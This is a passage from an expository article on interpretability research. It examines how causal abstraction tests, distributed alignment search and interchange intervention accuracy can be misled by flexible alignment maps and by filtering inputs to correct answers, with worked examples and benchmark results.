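Sutter and colleagues do not work out what remains of the theorem without the fifth assumption. Their definitions make it fairly easy to do so, however, because they allow a task to be any function from inputs to outputs, whether or not anyone wanted a network to compute it. For any network N, we can therefore define a task as

$$T_N(x) = \arg\max_y\, p_N(y \mid x)$$

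T_N is the task of giving the answer to which the network N assigns the highest probability, with a fixed rule for ties. Every network, even an untrained one, solves its own T_N, so the fifth assumption always holds for this task. If the other four assumptions also hold, the theorem covers every algorithm that computes T_N.

The argument from the appendix gives the converse, since an algorithm that abstracts the network must give the same answers as the network. Together, the two results show that, under the first four assumptions and with no limit on the alignment map,

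**an algorithm abstracts a network if and only if the two give the same answer to every input.**

This is a serious problem for the method, because interventions are supposed to distinguish between algorithms that have the same outputs, and they can't do that when the alignment map is unrestricted.

The problem affects networks that fail the intended task just as much as networks that solve it. Consider again the network that reports only whether the first two objects are equal, and suppose that its layers still preserve all four objects. The obvious algorithm makes one comparison. Another algorithm computes both equalities, compares them to get the correct answer to the full task, and then outputs whether that correct answer is the same as the right equality:

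| Left equality | Right equality | Correct answer to the full task | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | false |
| false | false | true | false |

This algorithm's final output always equals the left equality, so it gives the same answers as the network. If the network has enough layers for the extra steps, the theorem implies that the longer algorithm is also an abstraction of it. A researcher could then report that a network with chance accuracy computes the right answer internally but discards it in the last step. The unrestricted definition would support this claim even if the network made only one comparison.

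One could object that T_N makes "solving the task" meaningless, since no network can fail. It would indeed be useless for measuring competence, and a researcher who cares about the equality task still needs to know how often the network gets it right. The redefinition separates that from whether an algorithm gives the same answers as the network, which is all that the proof uses. The fifth assumption limits the theorem to algorithms for the intended task. It does not protect failing networks from the same trivial matches with other algorithms. (A researcher could instead keep the intended task and analyse only inputs that the network answers correctly, but that changes the claim in a different way.)

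The remaining disagreement is about the alignment map. *Causal Abstraction* warns against building into the theory the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. If the hypothesis is wrong, a theory that allowed only rotations would miss real structure, so the paper leaves the choice of map open and treats each proposed decomposition of a network as a hypothesis to test. Sutter and colleagues agree that the linear representation hypothesis may be wrong, but their theorem shows that if the choice of map is left completely open, the test can't reject any algorithm with the right outputs. They recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to believe the features they are looking for are linear. Other researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled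 way to do that.

### Exact and approximate abstraction

So far, one wrong answer has been enough to defeat an abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* describes exact abstraction as "all-or-nothing" and argues that researchers usually need a measure of degree. Its definition of approximate abstraction replaces the equation between the two states with a score:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\big[\text{Sim}\big(\tau(N_i),\, A_{\omega(i)}\big)\big]$$

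The researcher chooses Sim, which measures how similar or different the two states are; ℙ, which determines how often each intervention occurs in the test; and 𝕊, which combines the results into one number, usually by averaging them. The researcher can then set a cutoff for an acceptable approximation.

*Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with addition. One model adds whole numbers, and a simpler one adds only multiples of ten. We can compare them by rounding each number down to a multiple of ten. The sum of 17 and 25 is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simpler model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. The simpler model may still be good enough for someone who needs only a rough total.

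Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score of this type. *Causal Abstraction* notes that if every base input is also its own source, IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy. Accuracy is therefore one component of approximate abstraction, and its weight depends on the choice of ℙ. If a share p of the tested runs leaves the network unaltered, the score is

$$p \times \text{accuracy} + (1-p) \times \text{agreement on altered runs}$$

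The network that always answers "false" is right on 50% of balanced inputs, and a sufficiently flexible map can bring agreement on altered runs to 100%. With the same network and map, the score is 75% if half of the tested runs are unaltered and 99.995% if one in 10,000 is.

*Causal Abstraction* does not recommend one measure for all purposes. It suggests that safety may require an interpretation to be perfectly faithful on some inputs, but allow a looser fit on others. It also mentions an earlier proposal by Beckers and colleagues to use the largest difference over all interventions instead of an average. For a task with only two possible answers, this makes approximate abstraction as strict as exact abstraction, because a single wrong answer on an unaltered input gives the worst possible score.

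## What the measurement shows on networks that fail

A network that fails its task can still get a high score for approximate abstraction. Sutter and colleagues tested networks that had learned nothing and measured an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% in one experiment and close to 100% in another. These numbers depend heavily on how the alignment maps were found and how flexible they were.

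### How DAS trains an alignment map

To use distributed alignment search (DAS), a researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates that each of the algorithm's variables will occupy in that layer. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a base input and one or more source inputs.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with the values borrowed from the sources, and record its answer.
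3. Run the network on the same inputs, using the current alignment map to translate the activations, swap the chosen coordinates and translate back.
4. Adjust the map slightly, so that the network gives the algorithm's answer a higher probability.

Training looks for the map φ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_N^{\phi}\big(A(b,s) \mid b, s\big)$$

where A(b,s) is the algorithm's answer for base b and source s, and the probability is the one that the network gives to that answer after the swap. In the earlier example, where the algorithm predicted "true" after borrowing the left equality, training pushes the map towards one that makes the network output "true" as well.

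These answers come from the algorithm, which is always correct, so they contain information about the task that a failing network never learned. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on about a million such answers. With a flexible enough map, part of the task can be solved in the map instead of in the network.

### Three kinds of map

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map, each of which reflects a different assumption about how networks store information.

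The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable has to occupy its own set of neurons. The map needs no training. Sutter and colleagues chose each variable's set by adding one neuron at a time, always the one that reduced the loss most.

A linear map multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them without stretching them. Geiger and colleagues used this kind of map when they introduced DAS. Such a map can find a variable spread over many neurons, as long as the variable lies along fixed directions.

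The non-linear maps are reversible networks, or RevNets. A RevNet layer splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1)$$

F and G can be small neural networks of any kind. Subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ recovers x₂, and subtracting F(x₂) from y₁ then recovers x₁, so the layer is invertible even if F and G are not. Adding layers or making F and G wider makes the map more flexible.

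Geiger and colleagues had already noted that DAS works in principle with any invertible function that gradient descent can adjust, and that a non-linear function might suit a variable the network encodes non-linearly. They expected such non-linear functions to be hard to find in practice.

### Results on the equality task

On networks that solve the hierarchical equality task, linear maps give results that vary by layer and by algorithm. Geiger and colleagues report these IIA values for a network with 16 neurons per layer, with eight coordinates for each variable:

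| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Computes only the left equality first | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Stores the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Guessing gives about 0.50. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train the maps. Even so, the network seems to compute both equalities in its first layer and to have combined them by the third. When Geiger and colleagues searched over groups of neurons without any rotation, the best match for the algorithm with both equalities was only 0.60.

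Sutter and colleagues found the same decline across layers when they used linear maps, but not when they used a ten-layer RevNet. With this more flexible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer for both algorithms that use equalities, so the results no longer showed where in the network the variables were.

IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% even with the RevNet. This is surprising, because the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist for it too. Sutter and colleagues found that the RevNet could not fit even its own training data of 1.28 million interventions, on which IIA never exceeded 55%. When they cut the training set to 1,000 interventions, IIA on those examples rose above 99%.

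Sutter and colleagues also found that the network's activations were all different, but some were very close together. In layer 3, the smallest distance between activations for inputs that agreed on both equalities averaged 0.00033, compared with 0.015 for inputs that did not. The second distance is about 45 times the first, while the ratio for the raw inputs is about two. Training had brought the activations for inputs that need the same treatment closer together, which makes it hard for a map to recover which object came first.

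#### Equality networks with random weights

Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on equality networks with random weights, which had 50% accuracy. They kept the input at 16 numbers and varied the network's width, expecting that more neurons would give DAS more random structure to search through. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the layers were orders of magnitude wider than the input. They took this as a check that DAS does not create entirely new behaviour out of random structure.

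Sutter and colleagues kept the network at 16 neurons per layer and made the map more flexible instead. With their most complex map, IIA for the algorithm with both equalities rose above 80% in the first layer of an untrained network. This is the best of five seeds, so a typical run may have scored lower, but they also found that untrained networks are easier to match in later layers. The reassurance that Geiger and colleagues drew from small networks therefore holds for rotations but not for every map DAS can train.

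Sutter and colleagues say that CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark that tests causal interpretability methods on linguistic tasks, had also found above-chance results on random models. They cite *Interpretability at Scale*, a 2023 study of the language model Alpaca by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, among the works that raised the related concern that these methods may add information to a network instead of describing what it does.

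### Results on language models

The second experiment uses indirect object identification, a task in which the model must name the person who receives something. For example, if a text introduces Kristi and Juana and then says that Kristi gives a mango to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm whose only variable records the order of the names. If the text introduces A and B and then A gives something to B, the order is ABAB and the answer is B. If B gives something to A, the order is ABBA and the answer is A.

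The base sentence, about Juana and Kristi, has the order ABBA. If the experimenter takes the variable's value from a source sentence with the order ABAB, the algorithm's answer changes from "Juana" to "Kristi". The names still come from the base sentence, so a network that copied the source's answer would be wrong. Sutter and colleagues count only the two names as possible outputs, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

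They intervened at the middle layer of each Pythia model, assigned half of the coordinates to the variable, and trained each map for two passes over a million interventions. With a non-linear map, they found near-perfect IIA for untrained models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They could also fit the algorithm to fully trained models of every size, including the two that never learn the task, though the fit was worse for those two.

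The two smallest models could not do the task before or after training, yet their IIA was lower after training. IIA with such a map evidently does not measure how much a network has learned. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models may saturate late in training, so that their activations all point in similar directions and are hard for the map to separate, but they did not test this explanation.

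#### The 410-million-parameter model during training

For the largest model, the result depends on the map. An eight-layer RevNet map reached near-perfect IIA at every stage of the model's training, including before the first step, although the model starts to learn the task only around step 3,000. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, except for a dip at step 1,000. Sutter and colleagues think the model may be relying on overall word frequencies at that point and mostly ignoring the context, which would leave less for the map to use. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training.

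With a linear map, the match between the model and the algorithm roughly followed the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only at the end of training. A researcher using only linear maps would have concluded that the model acquires the algorithm as it learns the task, but one using an eight-layer RevNet would have seen no change.

These results are not completely stable. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the same model, they found perfect non-linear matches for most of them. One of the five models never learned the task. Another learned it, but they could not find a good map, probably because they had not tuned the map's training. The result can also depend on how long the map is trained. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then fell suddenly, so someone who stopped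 at step 5,000 would have reported that the algorithm did not fit.

### How IIA can be higher than accuracy

A network that is right half of the time in ordinary use can be right nearly always after an intervention. The alignment map can turn a mixture of two runs into activations that no input produces and that happen to give the right output, as in the proof of the theorem.

A network whose state is two numbers shows how this works. Its input is a whole number from 1 to 4, and the correct answer is "true" if the input is even and "false" if it is odd. The network copies its input into both numbers of its state, so the input 3 gives the state (3, 3). It answers "true" if the first number is larger than the second, and "false" otherwise. In ordinary use the two numbers are always equal, so the network always answers "false" and its accuracy is 50%.

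The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the input is even, and its answer is the value of that variable. Suppose the researcher claims that the first number of the state holds this variable. Taking it from source 4 and leaving the second number from base 1 gives (4, 1). The network answers "true", which is what the algorithm predicts, because 4 is even. The table shows all 16 combinations:

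| Source | Algorithm predicts | Base 1 | Base 2 | Base 3 | Base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | true | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | false | false |
| 4 | true | true | true | true | false |

The network matches the algorithm in ten of the 16 cases, so IIA is 62.5%, already higher than the network's accuracy. No linear map gives a higher IIA here. The ordinary states all lie on one line, so after a linear map the network can only compare the sizes of the source and the base, or always answer "false".

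A non-linear map can raise IIA by changing which states the mixtures are translated back to. Suppose it swaps (2, 3) with (3, 2) and (2, 4) with (3, 1), and leaves everything else in place. If the researcher takes the variable from source 2 and the rest from base 3, the map translates the mixture (2, 3) back to (3, 2), and the network correctly outputs "true". The swaps correct all four errors of this kind, raising IIA to 14 out of 16, or 87.5%.

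The two remaining errors occur when 2 is swapped with 2 and when 4 is swapped with 4. These swaps change nothing, so no map can correct them. They limit the score in the same way as unaltered runs do in approximate abstraction. If a share q of the swaps changes nothing, and the network's accuracy on the inputs in those swaps is a, then

$$\text{IIA} \le (1-q) + qa$$

In the example, q is 0.25 and a is 0.5, so the limit is 87.5%. If only one swap in ten changed nothing, the limit would be 95%. With objects made of real numbers, two random inputs are almost never the same, so q can be close to zero and the limit close to 100%.

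#### What else the coordinates contain

The same formula shows that a failing network can have a very high IIA only if the coordinates contain more than the variable. If the coordinates for the name order held only the name order, swapping them between two ABBA sentences would leave the network unchanged. If half of the swaps were between sentences with the same order, and the network were right on half of those, IIA could not exceed 75%. A near-perfect score in that case means that the coordinates also hold other information about the sentence, which the map uses to make the network give the right answer.

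The evidence from the equality task is weaker on this point. A third of the interventions swap the left equality, a third swap the right one, and a third swap both. If the coordinates held only the equalities, and the sources were independent, 5 in 12 swaps would change nothing. A network with 50% accuracy would get about half of those cases wrong, so its score could not exceed about 79%. The best result for an untrained network is barely above that limit.

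To look for such extra information, Geiger and colleagues first find the coordinates for a variable, then train a second rotation inside them to see whether a smaller part holds the identity of an input. In the trained equality network, they looked for the identity of the first object inside the coordinates for the left equality. IIA stayed at about 50%, so the coordinates seemed to hold the relation and not the objects.

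Geiger and colleagues got a different result with BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". IIA was 100% for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second. But the second rotation recovered the identity of a word from the same coordinates with an IIA of 97% or 98%. They concluded that the model had stored the two words and not the relation between them. The model solved its task perfectly, so even task success and a perfect IIA together are not enough to establish what the coordinates contain.

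### What the experiments add to the theorem

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so it does not apply to the untrained networks. The results on those networks show that researchers can find such maps in practice, which the theorem does not guarantee. Ordinary gradient descent found maps of at most ten layers that also worked on interventions held out from training, which a lookup table of the training examples could not do. Sutter and colleagues list why the maps work on new data as an open question.

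This makes the problem worse in practice than the theorem alone implies. Even when researchers test on held-out data, as they should, a correct algorithm can get a near-perfect score on a network that has learned nothing.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

One reply is to allow only linear maps. The best evidence for it comes from networks whose algorithm Sutter and colleagues chose themselves. The task has six objects in three pairs, and a pair matches if its two objects are equal. The answer is "true" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. One algorithm tests, for each outer pair, whether that pair and the middle pair both match, and returns "true" if either test succeeds. The other first tests whether at least one outer pair matches and then combines the result with whether the middle pair matches.

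Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second, with the same kind of training on interventions that had raised the "and" network's IIA to 100%. All of them were more than 99.9% accurate. In the second layer, where the chosen variables were supposed to be, the linear map gave a perfect match for the algorithm the network had learned. IIA for the algorithm it had not learned was about 75% in one case and 65% in the other. With the non-linear map, the difference almost vanished, so the results no longer showed which algorithm the network used.

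Linear maps are only a partial safeguard, though. Geiger and colleagues used rotations to raise IIA on random networks once the networks were wide enough, and modern language models have very wide layers. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues take this to mean that even a linear map may partly learn the task. The example with two numbers shows that IIA can exceed accuracy even with a simple map.

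The restriction can also hide a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues may have seen this in networks trained on the six-object task without a prescribed algorithm. In the last two layers, the match for the first algorithm under simple maps rose early in training and then fell, while the match under RevNets stayed near-perfect. The researchers suggest that the networks may have started with a simple encoding and moved to a non-linear one. But the same pattern would appear if the networks had stopped using the algorithm and the RevNets were compensating for its absence.

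How often this matters depends on how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found language models arranging the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These shapes are not necessarily a problem for linear maps. A rotation can still isolate the plane that contains a circle if the researcher gives the variable two coordinates, but linear maps may not be able to isolate other encodings.

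Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and unrestricted maps the non-linear representation dilemma. They admit that they are inclined to favour the linear hypothesis because of the large Pythia model's training curve, but say they cannot justify this formally. The argument from the curve is partly circular, because the linear map looks more trustworthy only if one already expects a good interpretation to improve as the network learns.

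Researchers who use probes have faced the same difficulty, since a complex probe can memorise the answers instead of reading them from the activations. Their proposals include measuring how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the length of the probe's description. CausalGym applied the test with arbitrary labels to causal methods. Sutter and colleagues think none of these proposals settled the debate about probes.

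### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Another reply is to keep the map flexible but make the test stricter. In the main experiment on language models, the training and test data shared no sentences but could share names. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with no names in common between the training and test data.

This distinguished the two networks, which the original test had not done. Even complex maps failed on the new names when the model was untrained. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map still matched the algorithm perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well. In their discussion, Sutter and colleagues say without qualification that the learned map fails to generalise to new names, but their detailed results show this failure only for the untrained model.

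The result fits the earlier calculation. To score near 100% on a network that fails, the map must use information beyond the name order, and the identity of the names is an obvious candidate. A map that depends on particular names will not work for others. The test also makes sense in principle because the algorithm treats all names alike. If the coordinates hold the algorithm's variable, changing the names should make no difference.

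But testing on new inputs does not always show when the map is doing the computation instead of the network. In the equality experiment, each object is a new list of four random numbers, so the objects in the test data almost certainly never appeared in training, yet the untrained network still reached an IIA of over 80%. The test has to change something the map relies on, and for equality it is less obvious what that would be. One could draw the numbers from a different range, for example, but a trained network might also fail there for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

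The evidence from new names is also narrow, because it comes from one task and one layer of one model. And a map can fail on new inputs either because the network lacks the algorithm or because the map needed more training, so the researcher still has to find out which. Sutter and colleagues failed to find a good map for one model that had learned the task, even with familiar names.

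## Choose the inputs: all of them, or only those answered correctly

A network that fails its task may still get many inputs right. Researchers often analyse only those inputs, which seems to satisfy the assumption that the network succeeds, without requiring it to be perfect. Whether this works depends on why the network got those inputs right, and on what researchers could have learned from the inputs they discarded.

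### How benchmarks for circuits and variables filter

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits, and methods for finding an algorithm's variables, in language models. They write that an analysis is meaningful only if the model can generally perform the task well, including on the inputs that supply the borrowed values. They set no minimum accuracy, but the lowest in their main circuit results is 71%, for Llama 3.1 8B on indirect object identification. Those results include GPT-2 Small only on that task, where its accuracy is 92%. Its accuracy on the other tasks is 10% or less.

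For finding variables, Mueller and colleagues use a stricter rule and drop every example in which the model answers the base input or any of its source inputs incorrectly. This can remove a lot of data. Gemma-2 2B gets 65% of two-digit additions right, so if its errors on the base and source inputs are independent, it gets both right in only about 42% of pairs.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test whether an interpretability method can separate different facts about the same thing, such as a city's continent and its language. They focus on correct answers because they want to understand why models succeed, and because methods might have different biases on incorrect predictions. For Llama 2 7B, they ranked the cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations by how accurately the model answered prompts about them, ranked the prompt templates the same way, and kept the top of each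 ranking. This left 2,800 of 6,828 items. For cities, they kept 800 of 3,552 names and 90 of 150 templates, or 13.5% of the possible combinations. The model's average accuracy was then between 94.3% and 97.1%, depending on the type of item, so a few of the remaining answers were wrong.

Filtering out the inputs a model answers incorrectly keeps an interpretation method from losing points for the model's mistakes. In one test, the experimenter prompts the model for the continent Paris is in and replaces the feature for "continent" with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The intervention succeeds if the model answers "Asia". Now suppose a model wrongly places a Peruvian town in Chile. If a method finds the country feature and moves it perfectly from a sentence about that town, the model will answer "Chile", and the benchmark will count a failure because the correct answer is "Peru".

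One could keep these cases by using the model's own answer about the town as the target, so that "Chile" counts as a match. But this works only if the expected output is an answer the model gives in an ordinary run. In the addition task, Mueller and colleagues look for a variable that records whether to carry a one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the variable's value comes from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the algorithm outputs 32. Since 32 is not the answer to either sum, the target has to come from the algorithm.

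Circuit scores need some success for another reason. Mueller and colleagues measure how strongly the network prefers the correct answer for the original input over the correct answer for an altered one. If m is this preference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component's activations replaced, the circuit's score is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

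Suppose the preference is 4 for the full network, −4 with everything replaced, and 2 for the circuit. The score is then 6/8, or 0.75. If a network hardly distinguishes the two answers, these values might be 0.1, −0.1 and 0.5, and the score would be 0.6/0.2, or 3. The denominator is so small that we can no longer learn much about the circuit from the score.

### Benchmarks that score saliency maps

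Researchers who test saliency maps against known relevant features keep only the inputs the network answered correctly, but for a different reason. An accurate map scores badly if the network did not use those features, and the researchers take a correct answer as a sign that it did.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested saliency maps on computer-generated pictures of simple objects, paired with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. A saliency map scores well on that question if most of the importance it assigns falls on the sphere. To avoid noise from wrong answers, Arras and colleagues chose the settings for each saliency method using only questions the network had answered correctly. The network was right on 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones.

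Arras and colleagues used artificial pictures because networks that classify photographs often rely on the background. Such networks have failed to recognise a cow on a beach and have labelled an empty green landscape as containing sheep. The artificial pictures all have the same plain background. Arras and colleagues also checked questions about colour separately, because an object's colour can be found only on the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02 on these questions, which they took as evidence that the network also focuses on the right object for other questions. The check is partly circular, because it relies on the saliency methods that the benchmark is testing.

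In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) count a network as having learned its problem if it reaches 80% accuracy on test images. Their networks sort images into two classes based on T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in a noisy background. They adjusted the strength of the shapes against the noise until the networks reached 80%, then scored saliency maps only on test images that every suitable network had classified correctly.

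### Right by another route

In the simplest problem in *XAI-TRIS*, images of one class have a T near the top left corner and images of the other have an L near the bottom right. A network could classify every image correctly by detecting only the T. Clark and colleagues count both places as relevant, since the absence of a shape is also informative, but they accept that a network using only some of the relevant pixels is equally correct. One of their measures allows for this by counting only how much of a map's importance falls inside the relevant area.

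It does not help when a network uses pixels outside that area. In some images, Clark and colleagues blurred the noise, so neighbouring pixels had similar noise. A network can then use the background next to a shape to estimate the noise on the shape and subtract it. These background pixels contain no information about the class on their own, but using them can make the network more accurate. Clark and colleagues decided that a good map should not mark them as important, so a map that correctly shows the network using them loses points. In the simplest problem, a linear classifier's accuracy rose from 89.7% with ordinary noise to 100% with blurred noise, even though the shapes were fainter. Across the benchmark, saliency maps mostly scored worse with blurred noise.

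Research on graph networks, which classify points joined by links, has the same difficulty. A common test plants small "houses" in a graph, each a square with a triangle on top, and treats the whole house as the correct explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the house led to the right prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone. It proposes searching for the smallest pattern that is enough for the particular network and using that as the standard. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for the same kind of network, also warns that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth in its decision.

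A correct algorithm can match a model poorly even on inputs that the model answers correctly. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry variable only in sums that the models had answered correctly. Even at the best layer, distributed alignment search (DAS) reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 65% for Llama and 35% for Gemma. The models may add by some other procedure, or they may store the carry in a form that DAS can't isolate.

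### How many correct answers are lucky guesses

Some correct answers have no route worth finding. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that it knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, where guessing means that its output is unrelated to the correct answer. If k is the share it knows, then

$$0.6 = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = 0.2$$

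Out of 100 inputs, the network can solve 20 and guesses on the other 80, getting 40 of those right. Keeping only the correctly answered inputs leaves 60, two thirds of which are lucky guesses.

With c equally likely answers and accuracy a, the share of lucky guesses among the correct answers is

$$\frac{1-a}{a\,(c-1)}$$

| Accuracy | Lucky share of correct answers, two choices | Lucky share of correct answers, four choices |
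|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 22% |
| 80% | 25% | 8% |
| 90% | 11% | 4% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.3% |

Lucky guesses are the biggest problem in tasks with only two possible answers, like the equality task. They are rare when the network has to produce a number or a word, because there are many possible answers.

It is also worse for interventions than for single inputs, because each intervention needs at least two. At 60% accuracy, the network knows one in three of the inputs that pass the filter, so it knows both inputs in only one in nine pairs. Imagine that an algorithm describes the network perfectly on the inputs it knows, and matches half of the time whenever a pair includes a guess. The IIA on the filtered data would be

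$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1 + \frac{8}{9} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{9} \approx 56\%$$

A researcher would probably reject the algorithm, although it is exactly right about everything the network knows.

A real network's answers rarely divide neatly into known and guessed. For example, a network that always picks the first option follows a simple rule on every question, and it is right whenever the first option is correct. The calculation still shows that when accuracy is modest, a correct answer may be weak evidence that the network knew the answer.

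### Errors that would have refuted the interpretation

Filtering can also make a wrong algorithm look right. The network that reports only whether the first two objects are equal answers correctly on just the half of the inputs in which the last two objects are equal. If we keep only those inputs, the second equality is always true, so the algorithm that computes both equalities gives the same answers as the network.

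Interventions don't expose the difference either. If the researcher copies the left equality from another retained input, both the algorithm and the network switch to that input's answer. Copying the right equality changes nothing in the algorithm, because its value is true for every retained input, and nothing in the network if the researcher has assigned that variable to activations the network ignores. The network therefore has an IIA of 100%, even with a simple alignment map, although its accuracy is at chance and it does not implement the algorithm. This happens because the filter removed every input on which the two disagree.

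A flexible alignment map makes this easier still. The network answers all the remaining inputs correctly, so Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies to them if its other assumptions hold. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes later entries to Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, reports that methods with non-linear components did substantially better at finding variables. These methods may have found variables that linear methods miss, or their maps may have done part of the computation. We can't tell which from a higher score on filtered data.

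Someone who uses a network on new inputs usually doesn't know the correct answers. If an interpretation holds only where the network is right, they can't tell whether it applies to a given input.

Filtering out the inputs a network gets wrong is still reasonable for narrow purposes. A researcher who wants to know how the network succeeds needs examples of success, and a benchmark that compares interpretation methods should not penalise them for the network's mistakes. But the resulting claim covers only the inputs that were kept, and a claim about the whole network also has to account for the others.

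### Making the filter safer

The simplest remedy is to report the share of inputs discarded and the rule for deciding what is correct. In the equality example, a discarded share of 50% would alert the reader immediately. The rule can matter as much as the network. Llama writes the correct name for 71% of indirect object identification prompts, so a rule based on the name it writes would discard 29% of the inputs. When Mueller and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the two names in the text, its accuracy was 100%, so that rule would discard none.

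Asking each question in several ways removes many lucky guesses. In the example with 60% accuracy, guessing has a one in eight chance of getting three independent versions of a question right. Of 100 inputs, the 20 that the network solves without guessing and about 10 lucky guesses would pass, so the share of lucky guesses among the inputs kept falls from two thirds to one third. With six versions, it falls to about 6%. Mueller and colleagues write each sum in six ways to isolate robust behaviour, and Huang and colleagues rank items by accuracy over many templates.

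However, the versions have to be different enough. If a network tends to choose the first option, moving the correct answer will reveal this, but rewording the question won't. Mueller and colleagues' multiple-choice data include such changes. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered 73% of a set of fairly easy school science questions correctly with the usual letters A to D, and 26% with randomly chosen letters. It may have relied on the familiar letters, or it may have learned the science but been unable to handle the new format. A filter that requires both answers to be right would keep at most 26% of the questions and would not show which explanation is correct.

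Researchers can also keep only inputs that the network answers confidently, for example those where the correct answer is much more probable than the next one. This is the easiest remedy to apply, but its effect is hard to interpret. When Arras and colleagues kept only correct answers with a probability above 0.99999, the score of the best saliency method, layer-wise relevance propagation, rose from 0.85 to 0.90. Removing lucky guesses can explain little of that gain. The network got only 1.8% of the simple questions wrong, so about 1.8% of its answers would have been lucky even if every question had only two possible answers. Removing those answers would have raised the average only to about 0.87, even if all their maps had scored zero. Most of the gain probably came from keeping questions that were easier for the network. The score rose by a similar amount, to 0.91, when Arras and colleagues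 kept only questions about large objects.

A confidence threshold has one advantage over a filter on correct answers, since we can apply it to new inputs without knowing the answers. But it can't detect when a network is confidently right for the wrong reason. The network that compares only two objects, for example, could be completely certain every time.

### Letting different algorithms hold on different inputs

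*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) divides the inputs by which algorithm matches the network on them, rather than by whether the network answers correctly. Its motivation is that a partial match is hard to interpret. If 70% of interventions agree with an algorithm, the algorithm could be mostly right or completely misleading.

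Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It answered all 1,000 possible inputs correctly, so filtering for correct answers would have removed none of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) could find the three numbers separately in the early layers, but only their complete sum at layer 11. In the layers between, algorithms that add two of the numbers first matched the network on some interventions but not on others. The researchers concluded that the same layer holds different quantities for different inputs.

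Their method assigns each input to one of several candidate algorithms:

1. Use DAS with a linear map to find the variable of each algorithm.
2. For each algorithm, test every pair of inputs in both directions and record whether neither, one or both interventions match. With the inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5, 1, 6, an algorithm that first adds the first two numbers predicts 10 in one direction (6 + 4) and 11 in the other (5 + 6).
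3. Starting with the inputs that match most often, build the largest group on which each algorithm still meets a chosen level of IIA.
4. Give the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.

Any inputs left over go to a trivial algorithm, which computes the whole answer in one step. It always matches, but it says nothing about how the network reaches the answer. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of an interpretation as the share of inputs that do not need the trivial algorithm:

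$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs given to the trivial algorithm}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

A stricter IIA requirement generally leaves more inputs to the trivial algorithm, so faithfulness trades off against strength. Combining algorithms improves this tradeoff. In a second task, GPT-2 Small classified logical expressions such as "not (true and false)" as true or false, again correctly for all 64 inputs. When Pîslar and colleagues required an IIA of 100% at layer 10, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. At a required IIA of 80%, every algorithm and combination covered all the inputs, so a researcher who accepted 80% would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

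This is more informative than keeping only the inputs answered correctly, because the inputs that don't fit are still counted. The method could also include an algorithm that gives wrong answers, but these experiments can't show how well that would work, since both networks made no errors.

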